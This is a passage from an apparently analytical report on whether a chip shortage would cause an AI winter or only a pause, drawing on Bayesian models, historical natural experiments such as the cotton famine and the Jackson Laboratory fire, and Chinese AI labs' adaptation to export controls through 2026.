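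These differences matter if the funder has a cut-off. Suppose it doubles its money if the approach works and loses everything if it doesn't, so funding another year makes sense only if it puts the probability that the approach works above 0.50. It continues at 0.61 or 0.69 but stops at 0.44, and then nobody runs the next test. One success in normal conditions would bring its estimate back up to 0.84, but the laboratory no longer has the money to achieve one, so in this model a winter can last for years without any further bad news.

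The shortage keeps the funder's belief from falling much only because it makes the test nearly useless. A funder at 0.69 knows little more than before about whether the approach is sound.

### An astronomer's version of the problem

The philosopher Jon Dorling applied the same reasoning to nineteenth-century astronomy in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). The moon's motion was speeding up in a way that Newton's theory did not predict. But the prediction also depended on the assumption that nothing, such as tidal friction, was noticeably changing the Earth's rotation. Dorling started with a probability of 0.90 for the theory and 0.60 for the assumption. After the failed prediction, the theory's probability fell only to 0.897, while the assumption's fell to about 0.003.

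Newton's theory survived because nearly all its serious rivals had the same trouble explaining the moon's motion. Similarly, in a chip shortage, a laboratory would probably miss its goal whichever approach it used. The shortage is a much weaker excuse if laboratories using a rival approach need just as many chips, have no more of them, and still keep meeting their goals.

Some philosophers reject this way of dividing blame. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard version begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and offers a different Bayesian version. *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* argues that scientists solve such problems by testing the side assumptions separately. This would help the funder, whose even odds on an excuse were only a guess. It could check whether chip prices had risen, and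 whether laboratories with plenty of chips had also missed their goals.

### What each cause predicts

Specialised hardware should get cheaper in a winter, when demand falls, and more expensive in a pause, when supply falls. But a fall in price does not by itself prove a winter, because a better or cheaper rival can also push prices down, as the Lisp-machine makers found.

Wages should fall in a winter, because fewer employers want AI researchers. In a pause they could rise or fall. Suppose a laboratory spends half of a fixed research budget on researchers and half on compute, and its supply of compute halves. The effect on wages depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for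 2014 to 2024. Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which means that researchers can replace compute fairly easily, for example by designing experiments more carefully. At that value, wages in the laboratory would rise by about 21% and the price of compute by about 58%.

Their other estimate is close to zero. It measures compute by the number of experiments a laboratory can run at nearly the size of its largest models. If that is the right measure, extra researchers add almost nothing without extra experiments. Even at an elasticity of 0.5, wages in the example would fall by a third. A laboratory could reduce this effect by training smaller models, since each experiment would then need less compute.

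The data can't show which estimate is better. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used one unit of compute for research for every three it used for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings inconclusive and cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could if the true ratio changed.

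The name "AI" should lose its value in a winter, when it reminds funders of broken promises, but researchers have little reason to drop it in a pause, when it still attracts money. A winter should also drive people out across the whole field, starting with those whose jobs depend on new money. In a pause, the people most likely to leave are those without chips, and many of them may move to a laboratory that has some.

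Studies of hydrogen and fuel cells, which went through a boom and a disappointment around the turn of the century, give some support to the prediction about winters. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012) found that the disappointment mostly affected places where high hopes had not led to stable institutions and long-term commitments. *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* (Konrad, Markard and colleagues, 2012) found that responses also varied by type of organisation. A university department with permanent posts should therefore outlast a company's two-year-old AI group.

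Research should change direction in both a winter and a pause. In a winter, researchers have a reason to try alternatives to the approach that failed, whereas in a pause they have a reason to keep the approach and make it work with fewer chips. Economists call the second response induced innovation, meaning research redirected towards using less of an input that has become scarce or expensive.

| What to look at | Capability-driven winter | Supply-driven pause |
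|---|---|---|
| Price of specialised hardware | Falls | Rises until supply recovers |
| Researchers' wages | Fall | Rise if researchers can replace compute, fall if they can't |
| The label "AI" | People avoid it | People keep using it |
| Who leaves the field | People throughout the field, especially those on new or short-term money | Mainly people without access to chips |
| Research that gains favour | Alternatives to the failed approach | Ways to do the same work with less compute |
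| How fast work resumes | Slowly, after somebody else pays for a success | Soon after chips arrive, if the teams still exist |

The predictions about hardware prices and about which research comes into favour are the most useful, because they are opposite or clearly different in the two columns. Wages are a poor test until there is a better estimate of how well researchers can replace compute.

### Whether real backers make allowances

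The model's funder makes full allowance for a shortage it knows about. Company boards appear not to do the same for chief executives when the whole industry has a bad year. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, studied 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. They found that a drop in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile, which the executives could not have caused, doubled the chance of a dismissal.

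Other researchers disagree. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Luck and CEO Turnover* reports that the data don't support the idea that boards widely blame executives for bad luck. But a later post, *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021), found that boards dismissed executives less often when returns were barely positive than when they were barely negative, even though such a small difference in returns reveals almost nothing about ability. Boards probably make some allowance for outside events, but it would be risky for a laboratory to assume they will allow for them fully.

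Investors also seem to judge excuses by how plausible they are. Barton and Mercer (2005), in *To blame or not to blame*, ran an experiment with 124 financial analysts. When a company blamed temporary outside events and the analysts found this plausible, they forecast higher earnings than when it gave no explanation. Such excuses could also backfire. Mercer said that when companies blamed the attacks of 11 September 2001 for bad results, this was credible for airlines but made little sense for some other firms (Emory University, 2004).

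Investors have good reason to be suspicious when a company blames outside factors for poor results. *Poor performance and the value of corporate honesty* (2015) found that companies that did this had problems of their own beforehand and stayed weak afterwards, while companies that blamed themselves began to improve. When a single laboratory blames a chip shortage, investors may therefore be reasonable to give the claim even odds of being true. The claim is much easier to check if the whole industry is short of chips.

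The sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about new technologies attract money and support, gives the model mixed support. *The revolution is conditional?* (2020) examined the expectations of people working on hydrogen fuel cells in five European countries. Their hopes typically came with conditions, many of them about policy and society. This is consistent with a funder believing that an approach will work if the laboratory can get chips.

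Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, note that people looking back tend to explain success or failure by the technology itself and forget the circumstances. They interviewed people about xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients, which had disappointed its supporters. One kidney specialist told them that transplanting a pig's kidney meant "going against basic biology", but expected stem cells to meet fewer obstacles. If a funder remembers a missed goal but forgets the shortage, their estimate will drift from 0.69 towards 0.44 without any new evidence.

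They also draw on an older idea called the certainty trough. People who do the research see its problems every day and are less certain than the people who use the results. Suppose a researcher starts at 0.50 and an investor at 0.90. After the same ordinary miss, the researcher falls to 0.25 and the investor only to 0.75. Researchers could then lose confidence while investment continues, like the uneasy researchers at the 1984 panel. But they may not admit it, because scientists sound much more certain when they are raising money, as Brown and Michael point out.

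A single probability also can't separate faith in one laboratory from faith in the whole field. Funders might give up on one company's product and still believe in AI. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) examined internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concluded that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels affect one another.

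### How a shortage could become a winter

A pause could turn into a winter even if every funder updated their beliefs correctly, because some firms can't afford to wait. Suppose a company borrows $500 million at 10% a year for a data centre, and the chips arrive eighteen months late. It owes $75 million in interest before its first sale. If it has only $50 million in cash, it can go bankrupt while its backers still think the technology works.

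AI companies have borrowed heavily. The Bank for International Settlements reports in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* that the largest cloud companies issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025. Most of these bonds had terms of over five years, which gives the companies time to survive a delay. Smaller firms are more exposed to a delay. According to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*, specialist providers of compute have borrowed about $35 billion against graphics chips and other assets.

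At first, a shortage would help borrowers who already had their chips, because the chips would gain value. Firms that had borrowed to build and were still waiting for deliveries would be in trouble, and they would be tempted to promise more. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015), a comparison of hybrid and fuel-cell cars, found that developers have a strong incentive to raise expectations when a technology depends on new infrastructure. Bigger promises might raise money for another factory, but they would also make the next missed deadline more embarrassing.

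Meanwhile, some customers would stop waiting. A hospital that can't yet buy a program to read its scans might sign a five-year contract with a radiology service. When the chips arrived, the program would work as promised, but the hospital wouldn't need it. The program's maker would lose the sale even though nobody had lost faith in the technology.

The chip shortage could also hide a technical limit. Cunningham and colleagues list data and human labour as possible bottlenecks in AI research, alongside compute for training, experiments and running models. A laboratory might be about to run out of useful data just as chips become scarce. It would discover this only when it had enough chips to train a larger model, after its backers had spent two years blaming the slowdown on the chip shortage.

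If a delay is longer than the shortage can explain, there may be a hidden limit. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides a rough way to check, using the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI agents complete half the time. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length, so it would double every fourteen months. Over 28 months, task length would grow fourfold instead of sixteenfold. If a laboratory's task length had only doubled in that time, a chip shortage that halved compute growth would not fully explain the slowdown.

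The yardstick assumes that compute, rather than researchers, limits the discovery of better methods. It will overestimate the delay if AI systems can speed up research without more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of feedback is getting stronger. If a laboratory progresses even more slowly than the yardstick predicts, the shortfall therefore needs more explanation.

The earliest warning would probably be a rise in borrowing costs for firms still waiting for chips, while chip prices stayed high. Detecting it would require comparing firms with and without chips, because the cost of insuring the big cloud companies' debt has already risen for other reasons. The BIS attributes that rise to the amount of borrowing and doubts about whether the projects will pay off.

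Cancelled orders and shorter waiting lists would be more serious. If chip prices then fell before deliveries recovered, demand must have dropped. That drop could still be harmless if customers were using AI as much as ever on fewer or different chips. If they were also using AI less, the pause would be turning into a winter.

Falling chip prices would then spread the damage. Loans secured by chips would lose their backing, and lenders would have to cut their losses whatever they thought of the technology. The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) reports a warning that the disruption could be comparable to the 2008 financial crisis. One danger is that chipmakers have bought stakes in AI laboratories that then buy their chips, so a fall in chip sales could also hurt the laboratories' investors.

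## What natural experiments show about losing equipment, materials, money or people

Economists have used fires, wars and budget cuts as natural experiments to estimate what happens when researchers lose equipment, materials, money or colleagues. Scientists usually recovered from losing things they could buy again, but often not from losing equipment they had built themselves. University departments did not recover from losing people. When an industrial material ran short while demand stayed strong, inventors quickly found ways to manage with less of it. None of these studies is about AI, where chips are both the scarce material and the main research instrument.

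### People, buildings and equipment

The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from universities, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used both events to compare the effects of losing scientists and losing facilities in German and Austrian departments. In the short run, losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, four times the drop from losing 10% of its facilities (0.05). Departments recovered from the bombing but not from the dismissals.

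These figures describe departments, not whole fields. A physicist who lost a post in Göttingen and found one in America may have contributed just as much to physics. The comparison also treats 10% of the staff and 10% of the buildings as losses of equal size. If the dismissed scientists were better than their colleagues, a department that lost 10% of its staff lost more than 10% of its ability.

A study of individual scientists seems at first to contradict the result on facilities. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) examines about a hundred accidents, crimes and natural disasters that damaged laboratories in Europe and North America. It matches each of 244 affected laboratory heads with a scientist elsewhere who had a similar field, career stage and publication record. Afterwards, the affected scientists published 16% less than their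 matches, and on average they had still not recovered 20 years later. The fall was about twice as large for the top 5% of papers as for the bottom half. Laboratory heads in the same departments who lost nothing were almost unaffected, so general upheaval at the university can't explain the fall.

Scientists who lost only things they could buy again had, at most, a dip in output in the first two years. The lasting damage came from losing things that scientists had made themselves, such as instruments, specimen collections and genetically altered animals. In January 2002 a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, caused damage that the university estimated at $4 million. One of the scientists said the worst loss was a collection of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop and might take just as long to replace.

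Baruffaldi and Gaessler explain this with a simple model. Each year, a scientist's stock of specialised equipment grows by the share of her time she spends building it, multiplied by the amount of general equipment she has. If she spends half her time on it and has one unit of general equipment, she builds half a unit a year, or seven units in 14 years, leaving aside wear and obsolescence. If a fire then destroys everything, she can use the insurance money to replace the general equipment within months, but she will need another 14 years to rebuild the specialised equipment.

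Scientists in older laboratories recovered from their disasters and were also more likely to move to new research topics. In very old laboratories, those who lost only off-the-shelf equipment became more productive afterwards, presumably because the replacements were better. But the heads of older laboratories also tend to be more senior and may have had more money and collaborators to help them recover.

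The two studies are compatible because a bombed department could recover by buying new standard equipment and hiring new people, even if some of its scientists never recovered.

### Where inventors turn when a material runs short

Induced innovation can either get more out of the scarce input or improve an alternative to it. In a theory by the economist Daron Acemoglu, the direction depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs.

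The theory assumes that inventors earn more by improving an input on which customers spend more. A shortage reduces the quantity customers can buy but raises the price, so total spending on the scarce input can rise or fall. Suppose the supply of one input halves and the supply of the other stays the same. With technology unchanged, the scarce input's relative price rises by a factor of 2^(1/σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. Relative spending on the scarce input therefore rises if σ is below 1 and falls if σ is above 1. If σ is 0.5, for example, the relative price quadruples and relative spending doubles, so inventors try to get more from each unit of the scarce input. If σ is 2, the relative price rises by only 41% and relative spending falls by 29%, so inventors improve the alternative.

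Cotton was an input with a workable alternative. In 1860 Britain got 77% of its raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. When the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the southern ports. The output of British cotton mills fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours. India could supply more cotton, but its cotton was dirtier and had shorter fibres and small seeds that were hard to remove.

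In *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2014) counted British patents for 22 types of machinery for preparing and spinning fibre. Three types were especially important for using Indian cotton: gins that remove the seeds, machines that open and beat the packed fibres, and carding machines designed to remove dirt. During the war, patents for these machines rose roughly threefold relative to the other 19 types. To check whether this could be due to chance, he repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three types, and almost none showed such a large rise.

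Inventors reacted within a year. They first modified existing carding machines. Patents for gins, which often needed a completely new design, peaked later, in 1863–64. Before the war, there were about five patents for the three types of machine for every 100 other patents. The ratio rose above 15 during the war and fell back to about six by 1867, even though imports of American cotton stayed low until 1870.

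Its results lasted longer. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker that had apparently sold no gins before the war, went through four gin designs in four years. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted about 22% of the Indian cotton they used in 1862 and 16% to 18% by 1866–68. The price of Indian cotton relative to American fell at first, as one would expect with India supplying much more of the market, but it recovered from late 1862 and stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American, but their relative prices stayed low. Inventors had paid them little attention because the quantities were small.

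Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, catalysts and electronics, are much harder to replace. China mined 98% of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, and prices rose 10- to 45-fold. They stayed high for about five years, until China lost a case at the World Trade Organization and relaxed its restrictions.

*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) compared manufacturing industries that depended heavily on rare earths with industries that did not. Outside China, an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation higher produced 7.4% more patents for using rare earths efficiently or replacing them. A Korean company, for example, patented a position sensor that needed no rare-earth magnet and gave the price rise as its reason. The paper found no clear effect in China,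 where manufacturers could still get the metals. The surge in patents disappeared after 2015, when supplies returned.

This is good evidence that the shortage changed what people invented, but it is a weaker test of the theory about direction because the patent count combines inventions that save rare earths with inventions that replace them. Alfaro and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution is well below 1 in many industries, as the theory requires, but they derive that estimate partly from the patents themselves. Their measure of exposure is more independent because it uses experts' judgments of how hard each metal was to replace with 2008 technology.

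People had reason to expect both shortages to last or return. *The Economist* wrote in August 1862 that southern cotton might be scarcer and more expensive "for some time to come and perhaps for ever". China had shown it was willing to restrict rare earths, and it did so again in 2025. A company that expected a shortage to end in six months would have less reason to pay for a new design.

Matt Clancy's *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention* adds the oil shocks of the 1970s and the jump in patents for remote-working technology during the Covid pandemic. But economists may also be more likely to study shortages that inventors responded to, since a shortage that people simply endured would make a much less interesting paper. These cases therefore probably exaggerate how reliably scarcity leads to invention.

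### Mice, grants and closed laboratories

Scientists can also run short of a material they need for research. On 10 May 1989 a fire destroyed much of the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, the world's largest breeder of research mice, and killed about 400,000 animals. The laboratory had supplied more than two million mice a year to over 11,000 scientists. In the first quarter of 1990 it sold 53% fewer mice than a year earlier, and it did not return to full capacity until mid-1991. It had kept breeding stock elsewhere, so no strain was permanently lost, but customers still had to wait for their orders.

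*Fire & Mice* (Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler, 2020) compared 43 mouse strains that ran short with 44 that did not. Researchers published fewer papers using the scarce strains, and the number stayed lower after the supply returned. Scientists whose orders the laboratory could not fill published less than similar scientists outside the United States, especially if they could not substitute another strain. They also moved to topics new to them.

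These results are preliminary, and the comparison between strains probably overstates the damage. If scientists write ten papers using an available strain instead of a scarce one, the gap between the strains widens by twenty papers, although the total is unchanged. But the fall in individual scientists' output suggests that some research was lost. A scientist whose laboratory burned down could order new standard equipment immediately. After the Jackson fire, customers across North America were short of the same mice at the same time, and many seem to have moved on to other research by the time they could buy them again.

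Temporary cuts in grants had lasting effects too. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) begins with an example from computing, where DARPA cut its budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million in 2004. The paper then examines 61 narrow federal research programmes in many subjects whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered. It uses records from 22 American universities to compare about 1,300 people who had depended on these programmes with 16,700 who had depended on programmes without such a cut.

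The affected researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and the missing papers tended to be more basic and more often cited. Their chance of appearing as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, but the additional patents were less influential. Their chance of starting a high-technology company fell by about 80% of the average rate, but that rate is only 0.23% a year, or about three people in a group of 1,300, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. The tax records don't distinguish a company's founders from its first employees, and the publication data cover only biomedical journals.

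Private sponsors replaced some of the lost money. Researchers' total funding fell by 14%, while private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any private money. Companies usually wanted rights to the results, which probably explains why patents increased while papers and start-ups decreased. Federal funding for the programmes returned to its old level within three years, but individual researchers' funding did not fully recover with it. The cuts hurt people who had not recently won a grant, so how a researcher fared depended a lot on when their existing money happened to run out.

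During the Covid pandemic, many scientists kept their jobs and equipment but could not get to their laboratories. Kyle Myers and colleagues surveyed senior researchers in the United States and Europe in April 2020 and found they were working 7.1 hours a week less than before the pandemic. Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021) repeated the survey in January 2021 for *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, and found the gap had shrunk to 2.2 hours. But 27% of researchers had started no new projects in 2020, compared with 9% the year before. Among those who did not work on Covid, new projects fell by 36%, or about one per scientist, while publications fell by only 9%.

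Closed laboratories were probably not the main reason scientists started fewer new projects. The drop was similar in almost every field, including those that don't need a laboratory, and biochemists reported a smaller drop than average. Gao and colleagues suggest that scientists had fewer of the meetings that lead to new ideas and collaborations, though more teaching, childcare and stress are also possible causes. Publications were less affected, perhaps because scientists used the time to write up old work, so counting only papers would miss most of the disruption.

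The surveys are weaker evidence than the studies of fires and grant cuts because the pandemic affected everyone. Researchers who worked on Covid reported almost no decline, but they had chosen that work, so they are not a proper comparison group. The second survey also came too early to show whether scientists later made up for the missing projects.

Restarting work can take longer than stopping it. A researcher quoted in *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Cancer Researchers in 2020* called the closures "a quick freeze and a slow thaw". Researchers at one large British institute expected a six-month delay to their own work, but thought major advances for patients could be delayed by nearly a year and a half because so many projects depended on one another. They made these forecasts during the disruption and may have been too gloomy.

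### What would carry over to a shortage of chips

The table compares what happened during each loss with what happened afterwards.

| What people lost | Effect at the time | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists, through dismissal | Departments produced much less | Output did not recover |
| University buildings, through bombing | Departments produced somewhat less | Output recovered |
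| Standard laboratory equipment | A dip of up to two years | Output recovered |
| Equipment scientists had built | Scientists published less | Recovery only in older laboratories |
| American cotton | More patents for using Indian cotton | Patenting back to normal by 1867 |
| Rare earths | More patents for saving or replacing them | Surge over after 2015 |
| Research mice | Fewer papers using the scarce strains | Use of those strains did not recover |
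| Federal grants | Fewer papers and start-ups, more patents | Programmes recovered, many researchers did not |
| Access and meetings during Covid | Shorter hours, fewer new projects | Hours mostly recovered, new projects unknown |

The results on dismissed scientists apply better to a capability-driven winter, when laboratories have to let people go, than to a supply-driven pause, when they can still afford to keep their staff. During a pause, some researchers might move to a company with more chips, which would hurt the laboratory they left but not AI as a whole.

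Chips resemble standard laboratory equipment because developers buy them from suppliers. AI researchers themselves build mainly software, datasets and trained models, which they can copy and which a chip shortage would not destroy. A laboratory that kept its team should therefore recover fairly quickly once it could buy chips again. Its models would be older by then, but so would its competitors' models if the shortage affected everyone.

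The mouse study is a reason for caution, because a doctoral student who can't get enough chips may choose a topic that needs few of them, build a reputation in it and stay there. Chips are more versatile than a strain of mouse, though, so the student could return to larger experiments without learning a new subject. The risk is probably greatest for university researchers, whose projects have to fit the length of a grant or a degree.

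University researchers might also turn to companies for computing power, much as those who lost federal grants turned to private sponsors. If the companies asked for similar rights in return, researchers would publish less openly. But in a winter, companies might be cutting back too, as they did after the expert-systems bust. The results on grant cuts would then understate the damage, because private money made up for part of those cuts.

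The Covid surveys are the least useful guide to a chip shortage, because AI researchers could still meet, teach and plan projects together during one. But as with Covid, a fall in new projects might not show up in publications right away. Researchers could keep publishing results from experiments they had already run, so the number of papers might stay steady for a year or more while they started less new work.

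The evidence from cotton and rare earths supports the earlier model's prediction that people would look for ways to use less of what had become scarce. For AI, the response would depend on what could replace the missing chips. Older or slower chips can do much of the same work as the best ones, so developers would probably adapt their software to them, as textile engineers adapted machinery to Indian cotton. It is less clear whether developers would also try to get more out of each chip or rely more on researchers' skill, because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, 2.58 and close to zero, lie on opposite sides of the dividing line.

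AI researchers would also need chips to test methods for saving chips, whereas the textile engineers could test a new gin with a small amount of cotton. A shortage would therefore make such methods both more valuable and harder to find. The extra difficulty may be slight if small experiments are a reliable guide to large models, but otherwise invention could be much slower than it was in the 1860s. The closest real case of such a shortage is that of Chinese AI developers, who have had limited access to the best chips since 2022.

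Strong demand could make the problem worse. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and uses 700 to serve customers and 300 for research. For a year it can't buy any more, and its customers' use grows by 30%. Serving them all would then take 910 chips, leaving 90 for research, a fall of 70%. The company would earn more from its customers, but it would have far fewer chips for finding ways to serve them more efficiently.

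## AI research under scarce computing power, 2022 to 2026

American export controls made advanced chips scarce for Chinese AI developers, and in 2026 developers almost everywhere ran short of computing power. In both cases people still wanted to use and fund AI, and no winter followed. Developers rationed their services, looked for other suppliers and kept planning larger models. But the total supply of computing power kept growing, so neither case shows what would happen if that growth stopped.

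### How DeepSeek trained a large model on restricted chips

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so the American chipmaker Nvidia designed versions with slower links for Chinese customers, including the H800. A year later the government restricted those versions too. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been one.

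DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company trained a large language model on 2,048 H800 chips. The final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments.

One method that kept the cost down was mixture of experts, which is unrelated to expert systems. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, the word or part of a word that a language model processes at one time. Most layers contain 256 small networks, from which the program picks eight for each token, plus one more that every token uses. Each weight in use needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes roughly 74 billion operations instead of 1.3 trillion. The real gain is smaller than this 18-fold difference, because a model that used all its weights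 for every token would probably perform better.

The small networks sit on different chips, so data has to travel between them. Chips in the same server exchange data much faster than chips in different servers. DeepSeek therefore sent each token to at most four servers, and its engineers wrote low-level code that moved data while the chips were calculating.

A second method saves memory when a model generates text. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the program stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token and reads them back each time. In a long conversation, the chip spends most of its time reading these lists. *DeepSeek-V2* (2024) introduced a way to store one short list instead and work out the keys and values from it. In DeepSeek's design, each layer stores 576 numbers per token instead of 32,768. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch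 coming?* (2026), the method needs three to four times as much arithmetic for this step, but that is worthwhile when chips would otherwise be idle while data arrives from memory.

DeepSeek also did most of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory they need and can double a chip's speed. Eight bits allow only 256 values. If a program scales a whole table to fit its largest entry, one huge entry can make the small ones round to zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in separate groups, some with only 128 members, so a huge entry could affect only its own group. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

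### Whether scarcity caused these methods

The basic ideas are older than the export controls. Noam Shazeer and his colleagues at Google published a very large mixture-of-experts model in 2017, and in 2019 Shazeer published a simpler way to store fewer keys and values. Nvidia, Arm and Intel proposed a common 8-bit format for AI in September 2022, a month before the controls began. None of these companies was cut off from advanced chips. They had a commercial reason to make AI cheaper, and DeepSeek would have had the same reason without the controls.

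Scarcity shows most clearly in the engineering. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the links between H800s in a server carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the unrestricted chip. During training, DeepSeek's engineers avoided a common technique that splits each layer's arithmetic across several chips, because the slow links made it inefficient. This is induced innovation like that in the cotton mills, where engineers first modified the machines they already had.

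It is hard to say how much the chip shortage improved DeepSeek's training efficiency. The natural comparison is with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they publish little about how they train their models and may have made many of the same improvements. The export controls probably made DeepSeek work harder on known ideas and adapt them to slower links between chips. They don't seem to have changed its goal of building a large language model much like everyone else's.

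### Larger models, foreign data centres and Huawei chips

Other Chinese laboratories also kept trying to build larger models. Efficiency was helping Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, build bigger ones with the chips it could get. It used DeepSeek's way of storing keys and values in Kimi K2.6, and it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Within weeks, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that the company wanted more of Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation, for a significantly larger successor.

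Moonshot may have been able to get many advanced chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the company had acquired servers with banned Blackwell chips and used others in Thailand, probably for training. He also accused it of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, in this case those of Anthropic's Fable. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with Kratsios (Stan, 2026, *White House*). If Kratsios was right, K3 is poor evidence of what a laboratory can do without advanced chips.

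Chinese companies have also switched some of their work to Chinese chips. 虎嗅网's *没有英伟达，大模型也能跑？* (2026), an article for investors, reports that Z.AI runs its models for customers on a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips, and that the delivery company Meituan trained a large model on domestic hardware. But Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches only 30% to 35% of its theoretical speed when refining a model with a trillion weights, compared with 40% to 50% for Nvidia's H100. At the midpoints of these ranges, the Huawei chip would do about 28% less work than the Nvidia chip if both had the same theoretical speed.

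In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chip was already handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's "DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips" (December 2026). Answering users' questions is easier to move to unfamiliar chips than training, because a company can move one model at a time and a failed server interrupts only a few users. DeepSeek is still short of computing power. It raised the price of its larger V4-Pro model, which 虎嗅网 attributes to a lack of high-end computing power. A planned site in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 chips won't open until 2027 or 2028.

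The institutions are changing more than the research goals. MiniMax used to rent computing power but has started building its own capacity with domestic chips. Z.AI is investing about 30 billion yuan in computing. These companies are coming to own data centres, which will tie up a lot of money if their models fall short of expectations. Demand has been sufficient so far. Moonshot had to stop accepting new Kimi users after K3 came out because it couldn't serve them.

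### The November rule and Moonshot's expected delay

Under earlier export controls, Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for data centres abroad that would give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

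That would mean two major releases in two years instead of four, though each could include more improvements, so progress would not necessarily halve. The estimate is a conditional forecast made a week after the rule began, and the people who passed it on may have wanted to influence how Washington enforced it. It is still a useful guess, because it comes from people close to a company the rule would hurt. They describe a delay of months and expect the company to keep going.

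Z.AI was already behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights. It had planned to release the model in November, and the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. But one of Reuters's sources blamed the delay so far partly on better American defences against distillation. Z.AI had lost some access to other companies' models as well as to chips, so its delay can't be used to measure the effect of a chip shortage alone.

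In the meantime Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, by the company's own assessment, performs as well as models three or four times its size. One would expect this from a laboratory that has to wait for chips. Z.AI's plans for GLM-5.5 show that it still thinks the larger model is worth building.

According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that keeping export controls on chips and stopping smuggling, remote access and distillation could widen the American lead considerably in three to five years. He has an obvious commercial interest in this, but Moonshot also expects Chinese laboratories to fall behind for lack of computing power. Neither has suggested that large language models have stopped improving.

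### The worldwide shortage of 2026

In a pause caused by short supply, the price of renting a scarce chip should rise. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in 量子位's *硅谷AI现状*. It rose even though the H100 dates from 2022 and computer hardware usually gets cheaper as it ages.

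Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI's inputs, estimated in May how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It assumed that Nvidia's main Blackwell systems, which make up about 40% of the world's supply, all ran one model, Kimi K2.6. The answer depended mostly on how much text the model had to read before replying:

| Text to read, in tokens | Typical use | Tokens the chips could write per second |
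|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | Writing software | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | Long software tasks | 500 million |

Epoch estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, their potential demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Total use of AI has been growing about tenfold a year, and Epoch expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, so the ratio of demand to capacity rises about 2.9-fold each year.

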